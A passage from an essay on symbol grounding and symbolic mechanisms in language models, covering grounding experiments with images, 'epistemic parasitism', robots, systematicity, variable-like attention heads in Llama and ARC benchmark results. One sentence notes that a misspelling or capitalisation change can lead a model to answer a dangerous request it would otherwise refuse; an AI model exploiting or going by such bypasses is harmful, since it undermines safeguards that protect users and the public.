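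A sceptic can object that this experiment only links tokens to other tokens, and for the transcripts that is correct. Someone watched the scene, recognised a book and wrote down the word, so the scene token is as arbitrary as the spoken one. A model that connects them has learned something like a bilingual dictionary. The transcriber had already told books from other things by their features, which Harnad considers the essential work. Wu and colleagues accept that the transcript version can be seen as a study of how models bind symbols to one another.

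They then repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. A vision network that had learned from images alone turned each photograph into patch vectors, whose values change gradually with the light. To make the different scenes, they used an image generator to paint over the object. The original photograph still made the correct word more likely, though the effect was somewhat smaller. Again, switching off about 13 attention heads that drew on the object's patches did more damage than switching off random heads.

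The objection is much weaker against this version. No transcriber had replaced the book with a word, so the model had to connect "book" with something about how books look. The patch vectors are called tokens, but that only means they are units of input. Calling them representations doesn't distinguish the model from people, whose brains also seem to connect words with representations. A better criticism is that the experiment tested only nouns, and that predicting the right word falls well short of doing the right thing with the book, which Harnad requires.

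### Borrowed grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé argue that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. People have already connected their words with the world by perceiving things, acting on them and answering to one another for what they say. A model trained on their writing picks up the resulting patterns. It learns that people call snow white, but has no access of its own to snow. Floridi and colleagues call this "epistemic parasitism".

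Floridi and colleagues express the argument in category theory, a branch of mathematics that represents processes as arrows. In their diagram, an arrow for experience runs from people to the world. The model's route has no such arrow and ends with a human reader who takes the output to be about something. The diagram makes the claim precise but can't prove it, because Floridi and colleagues chose which arrows to draw. Their opponents think training gives a model an indirect link to the world, which the diagram leaves out.

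Floridi and colleagues grant that some of a model's internal states may track features of the world, but they consider this tracking derivative because people did the observing. Yet people also rely on others' observations, for example when they talk about enriched uranium, and Floridi and colleagues count reading reliable documents as one way of connecting with Paris. They could answer, as Harnad does, that a human reader has grounded other words in her own experience. This answer works well for Paris, since the reader has seen other cities, but less well for a blind person's "red", because she has no experience of colour. If she can refer to red by relying on sighted speakers, a borrowed link is sometimes enough for reference. The sceptic then has to explain why the borrower must have grounded other words first.

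Chalmers's test, which is to drop the disputed word, removes part of this disagreement. Floridi and colleagues and the defenders of text-only models agree that these models are connected to tomatoes only through people. They still disagree about whether a model's internal state can be about tomatoes in its own right if that is its only connection to them.

Floridi and colleagues extend their argument to images and use it against Wu's experiment. They say that a photograph is itself a representation people made with a device, so a model that connects "Paris" with pixels still has no access to Paris. This is less convincing than their argument about text. An automatic camera can record snow when no one is there, so the picture's physical connection with the snow does not come from anyone's understanding, and the model can't have borrowed that connection from a person.

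### Robots that learn from images and actions together

The movement ratings and Harnad's demand for action are both reasons to consider robots that learn from images, language and movements together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. The training data for such models include the robot's sense of its own position and descriptions of tasks. If someone tells such a robot to put the red blocks in a box, training can strengthen an internal state because it helps the robot pick up red blocks. The robot fails if that state responds to green ones.

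On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, this kind of selection is a more direct route to reference than human feedback on text. They warn that the state may not match any human concept. A robot that picks fruit might have one state for both red and orange, because it picks fruit of either colour. An engineer who labelled this state "red" would be wrong about what it represents.

Harnad's view of the robot depends on how it learned. He requires trial and error with correction, which copying recorded movements does not involve. Trying to pick up a red block, failing and adjusting is much closer. A robot that had learned ten categories this way would be far short of the 1,000 in his minimal grounding set, and further still from having all of a person's abilities. But it would have started on the kind of learning that he says text-only models cannot do.

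Chalmers's position changes less, since he never thought that thinking in general required a body. He allows that a robot might gain practical know-how that a text-only model lacks. He also cites research in which a text-only model's representations needed only brief training to be adapted for bodily action, which suggests that the model had already learned much of the structure from text. In his view, sorting blocks would not show that a robot fully understands "red", because he connects full understanding with the experience of colour.

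Training models on robot actions could also help to explain the poor movement ratings. If models do badly because they have no bodies, this training should improve their ratings more than additional descriptions of movement would. If the descriptions helped just as much, the problem was probably a shortage of text.

Floridi and colleagues are the most sceptical about robots. They say that a system with its own causal connections to the world, such as a robot, would partly solve the grounding problem. But they reject current robots because these process digital sensor data and lack the rich experience that people have, and they call it contentious whether a more sophisticated robot could ever qualify. This leaves their requirement unclear. They may require only a causal link that does not pass through human writing, which a robot that sorts blocks by colour has, or they may require experience,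 in which case the sorting can't show whether the robot qualifies.

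## Abstract patterns: symbols as placeholders inside a network

The first speaker in the opening dialogue thinks that language models fail to understand because they handle symbols. For decades, though, the best-known complaint about neural networks was that they could not think because they did not handle symbols. Newell and Simon had called symbol systems necessary for general intelligence, and in 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument against networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They accepted that networks have states that represent things, but objected that these representations lack parts that a system can recombine, as a speaker recombines the words of a sentence.

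Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence was that thought is *systematic*, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs. A symbolic system has this property automatically, because it represents the first thought with separate items for dogs, chasing and cats, and can reorder them to represent the second. A tourist who has memorised a phrase book may be able to say that the hotel is near the station but not that the station is near the hotel. They thought that nothing in the design of a network prevented it from having the same kind of gap.

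Their argument leaves defenders of networks with a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* sets out. If networks cannot explain why thought is systematic, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by building a symbolic system out of simulated neurons, they are not an alternative to symbols.

This complaint is compatible with Searle's, because symbols could be necessary for thought without being enough for it. But the two complaints use "symbol" in different senses. The man in the Chinese room handles marks that he knows only by shape, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted internal items that can fill different roles in a structure, which is close to the placeholder sense. A sceptic who says that a model fails both because it has symbols and because it lacks them needs to specify which sense she means each time.

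### A pattern with blanks

Suppose someone gives a model these made-up syllables and asks what comes next:

ka lo ka, mi tu mi, so ne

In both complete groups, the third syllable repeats the first, so the pattern is A-B-A. A system that has this pattern sets A to "so" and B to "ne" in the last group, and answers with the value of A, which is "so". If the examples had been "ka lo lo, mi tu tu", the pattern would have been A-B-B and the answer "ne". The two rules are:

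A-B-A: f(A, B) = A

A-B-B: f(A, B) = B

Neither rule includes a specific syllable, so each works with any syllables. A system that only recorded which syllable had followed which would have no answer here, because nothing has followed "ne" yet.

The psychologist Gary Marcus based much of his case for variables on patterns like these. In *Rule learning by seven-month-old infants* (1999), he and his colleagues played babies groups of syllables that all followed one pattern. When the babies then heard entirely new syllables, they paid attention longer if the pattern was also new.

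In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that many networks could not extend a rule in this way. One of his examples is a network trained to copy binary numbers that all end in 0. When shown 1111, people copy it correctly, but the network produces 1110. The connections to its last output unit were trained only to produce 0, and what the network learned about copying the other digits did not carry over to them. Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables and operations that apply to any value of a variable.

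A network can handle variables in principle. Smolensky et al. (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, translated symbol-processing programs into a type of transformer, the same kind of network as GPT-2. They note that this shows what such networks can compute, but not what they learn.

### Three stages inside a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for learned variables in 13 open models. They gave the models A-B-A and A-B-B patterns made of random tokens. Llama 3.1 70B, the model they studied most closely, completed 95% of the patterns correctly after two examples. Three groups of attention heads did the work in turn. In the syllable example, they would operate like this:

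1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* act at the third item of each complete group. At the second "ka", they look back to the first "ka" and bring forward its position in the group instead of the syllable. This in effect labels the item as an A.
2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* act at the end of the text, where the model has to answer. They look back to the third items of the earlier groups, both labelled A, and predict that another A comes next.
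3. In the later layers, *retrieval heads* look for the item that fills A in the unfinished group, and copy it. The model answers "so".

Yang and colleagues call the labels variables because a label is the same whichever token fills it, and because it refers to something stored elsewhere, the way a page number in an index refers to a page.

A head that seems to carry the label A might really carry the syllable "ka". To separate these possibilities, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like this one:

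- ka lo ka, mi tu mi, so ne
- lo ka ka, tu mi mi, ne so

The correct answer to both is "so", and the complete groups end in the same syllables, "ka" and "mi". But those syllables fill A in the first prompt and B in the second. The researchers ran the model on the second prompt, recorded what the heads produced at "ka" and "mi", and inserted this into the same places while the model processed the first prompt. If the heads carried only syllables, nothing should change. If they carried labels, the model should now treat the first prompt as A-B-B and move towards "ne". They measured this shift as

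s = (ne* − so*) − (ne − so)

where "ne" and "so" stand for the model's scores for the two answers, and the asterisks mark the scores after the change. If "so" led by 4 points before the change and by 1 point after it, s is 3. A fairly small set of heads produced shifts in the expected direction, at the expected places in the text.

That test shows that changing these heads can change the answer. To find out whether the model needs them, Yang and colleagues switched off heads in order, from the largest shift to the smallest. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the heads that had produced the smallest shifts in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same drop.

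The Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were nearly perfect at the task after ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head in the same order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared when Llama worked on analogies between strings of letters and between words, such as pairs of opposites. But the heads most involved in the word analogies were often different, so the model does not seem to have a single mechanism that handles variables in every task.

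### How close the labels come to true variables

Unlike the *x* of algebra, the labels in Llama keep some trace of the tokens that fill them. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across many prompts with two patterns, one expected if a head carried only the label and the other if it carried only the token. The symbol abstraction heads' outputs had a correlation of 0.56 with the label pattern and 0.24 with the token pattern, so they carried some information about the token. For the symbolic induction heads, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.03.

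Part of each output was still abstract. The researchers trained a probe, like those used on Othello-GPT, to tell A-B-A from A-B-B using the heads' outputs for one set of tokens, then tested it on a completely different set. The probe was right more than 98% of the time, which would be impossible if the label and the token were thoroughly mixed together.

An earlier version of Yang and colleagues' paper suggests that the leak might help explain *content effects*, in which a problem's subject matter affects how well someone reasons about its form. People are more likely to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion, and language models show a similar weakness. If leaky variables cause this in models, something similar might happen in brains, but nobody has shown either. Content effects make it harder to argue that models fail to reason abstractly because their variables are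 imperfect, since human reasoning is imperfect in the same way.

There are two other reasons for caution. In these patterns the first item is always A and the second is always B, so the label A could equally mean "same as the first item". That kind of variable is more limited than the *x* of algebra, which can appear anywhere in an equation. Also, the tokens came from the model's own vocabulary, so it already had embeddings for them. Combining familiar tokens in an unfamiliar way is an easier test than the one Marcus's network failed, which used a digit that had never appeared in that position during training.

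In the placeholder sense, Llama does not deal entirely in symbols. Some of its heads handle something like variables, and others carry particular tokens. The variables are evidence of competence because they let Llama apply a pattern to new cases, but they have little bearing on whether it grasps what words refer to. The syllables in the example mean nothing, and a system can set A to "so" without knowing that "so" is also an English word.

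### Symbols as a description of the problem

Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred from what people can do that minds contain symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that this inference is now much weaker, because networks built without symbols can do similar things.

Griffiths and colleagues rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. Aerodynamics explains why wings can keep a bird in the air, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how the bird flies. They place symbolic systems such as grammar and logic on the first level, because these describe the problem a thinker has to solve and what a correct solution looks like. They place networks on the second, because these describe how a brain or a machine solves the problem, at least approximately. On this view, A-B-A exactly describes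 the syllable puzzle, but answering "so" doesn't show that someone has an A in their head.

Their evidence covers three abilities that researchers used to treat as signs of symbols:

- **Combining familiar parts in new ways.** Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination they are unlikely to have met in training.
- **Producing new structures.** About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated in one study had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.
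- **Learning from a few examples.** Networks can acquire this ability through *meta-learning*, in which they practise on many small learning problems before attempting a new one.

Meta-learning also makes networks' mistakes more like people's. People learning made-up rules for combining words often take shortcuts that a strict rule-follower would not. Networks trained with meta-learning matched the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models did.

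Griffiths and colleagues do not claim that networks match people. A misspelling or a change in capitalisation can lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Language models learn from trillions of words, whereas people need perhaps 10 million to 100 million. Networks have shown these abilities only after training on material that symbolic systems produced, such as language, computer code and mathematics.

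This last limit matters most for the argument, because a network that learns from the products of a symbolic system might imitate them by other means or acquire a symbolic system of its own. Behaviour alone does not distinguish the two. Griffiths and colleagues accept this and say the truth probably lies somewhere between networks that simply implement symbols and networks that do without them. One of them, Taylor Webb, had also worked on the Llama study, in which variables are meant to describe how the model solves the problem as well as the problem itself.

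### Roles and fillers in the vectors

Another of the group, Thomas McCoy, has since made a stronger case for symbols inside networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from a difficulty close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's. Simply adding up the vectors of a sentence's words would lose their order. Paul Smolensky, who had argued that networks work below the level of symbols and is a co-author of the new paper, proposed a solution in 1990. Each word's vector, called a *filler*, combines with a vector for its *role*, such as subject or object:

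E = W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + f₃⊗r₃) + b

Here E is the vector for the whole sentence, each f is a filler and each r is its role. The sign ⊗ means that every number in the filler multiplies every number in the role, and W and b reshape the result. Suppose the filler for "dogs" is (2, 1). If the subject role is (1, 3), the products are 2, 6, 1 and 3. If the object role is (3, 1), they are 6, 2, 3 and 1. The products differ even though the filler is the same, so the network can represent who is chasing whom.

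McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal vectors of seven language models, then replaced those vectors with ones computed from the formula. They did this most thoroughly with GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks involving arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The model's accuracy fell by at most about 2.4 percentage points on any task.

They also used the formula to edit the model's vectors. In one test the input was "The economists stopped the polite tourists". They subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model then responded as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective like this worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was about 90%.

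McCoy and colleagues tested whether the models store "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object" as two unrelated items, like two entries in the phrase book. They left certain pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, they might include "scientist" only in roles other than subject. In most cases the formula still predicted the missing pairs far better than it could have if the pairs were unrelated. This is good evidence that the models combine words and roles systematically, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said a thinker must.

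McCoy and colleagues conclude that symbolic structure is probably important for intelligence, since networks learn it without anyone building it in. A supporter of Griffiths and colleagues could reply that the formula is only an approximation, that the researchers chose which roles to try, and that about one edit in ten failed. The two sides now agree on a good deal, and their disagreement is partly about how close an approximation must be to count as symbolic structure. Neither answer fully supports the older critics. If networks do implement symbols, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that thought requires them, but anyone who held that symbols must be innate has to explain how these networks learned them.

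A 2026 blog post, *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, defends the opposing view that symbols are mainly tools outside the head. On this view, people write equations because they are good at spotting patterns and bad at logic, and with effort they learn to do some of the work without paper. The post reports an experiment in which people who had worked through examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, scored near chance on questions about the general rules. It also notes that Google DeepMind's 2024 system for the International Mathematical Olympiad reasoned in the formal language Lean and reached silver-medal level, while its 2025 system reasoned in ordinary language and reached gold.

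The comparison between medals is weak evidence, because the later system may have been better for other reasons. The babies in Marcus's experiment also pose a problem for this view, since they noticed an abstract pattern long before anyone taught them to write. But noticing a repetition is much simpler than doing algebra, so the post could still be right about mathematics.

### What a test score shows about mechanism

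Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on A-B-A and A-B-B patterns to compare the networks' scores with their internal workings. They calculated the average difference between a network's vectors for the two patterns at the third item, then used it to try to switch the network from one pattern to the other. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the network then gave the other pattern's answer.

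In one series of experiments, some tokens appeared only as A during training and others only as B. When every token was restricted to one role, the networks still scored close to 100% on new prompts of the same kind, but the flip rate was near zero, compared with 98% when any token could fill either role. The networks had apparently learned each token's role, which made a variable largely unnecessary. Two networks could therefore get the same score using different methods.

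A different test could tell them apart. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that the A tokens now appeared as B, networks with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed if they had trained on fixed roles. Networks with larger vocabularies handled the reversal. A score can therefore be evidence about mechanism if the rival mechanism would fail the test.

More varied training data generally made variable-like items more likely. With 100 tokens and two rules, networks reached 95% accuracy with a flip rate of only 5%, but training on ten rules raised the flip rate to 95%. The design of the network mattered much less. Most of the networks had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, so that design can learn variables, even though Yang and colleagues found no robust sign of them in GPT-2 itself. Even a network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100%, though nobody yet knows how. However, these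 small networks reproduced only the first of Llama's three stages.

François Chollet's ARC tests measure abstraction on harder problems. A typical puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), every puzzle in the second version of the test is unique, and none requires language or specialised knowledge. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on this version in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". The average human test-taker scores 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

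Progress has been similar in the annual ARC competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 24%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a best score of 91.25%.

These results are strong evidence that current systems can find and apply an unfamiliar abstract rule, but much weaker evidence about how they do it. Chollet and colleagues call the "refinement loop" the defining theme of the 2025 competition. In this loop, a system works on a program for each puzzle and improves it step by step. The program contains variables, whether or not the network that writes it has any inside. Low scores are just as hard to interpret. o3's score of 3% did not show that it lacked variables, since Llama 3.1, an older and weaker model, had something like them for simple patterns.

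The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model at the same effort setting scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 98.6% when the setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. The score therefore depends on the setup as well as the model.

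Astra's notes contain placeholders. It invented a shorthand for each game, in which "P=(24,20)" might record the player's position and later notes could give P a new value. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, though he added that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works or how robust this ability is. But the notes fit the opposing view equally well, because a written P is a symbol used as an external tool. To find out whether Astra also has variables in its vectors, researchers would have to alter those vectors and see whether its answers change, as Yang and colleagues did with Llama. Outside researchers cannot do this because OpenAI has not released the model's weights.
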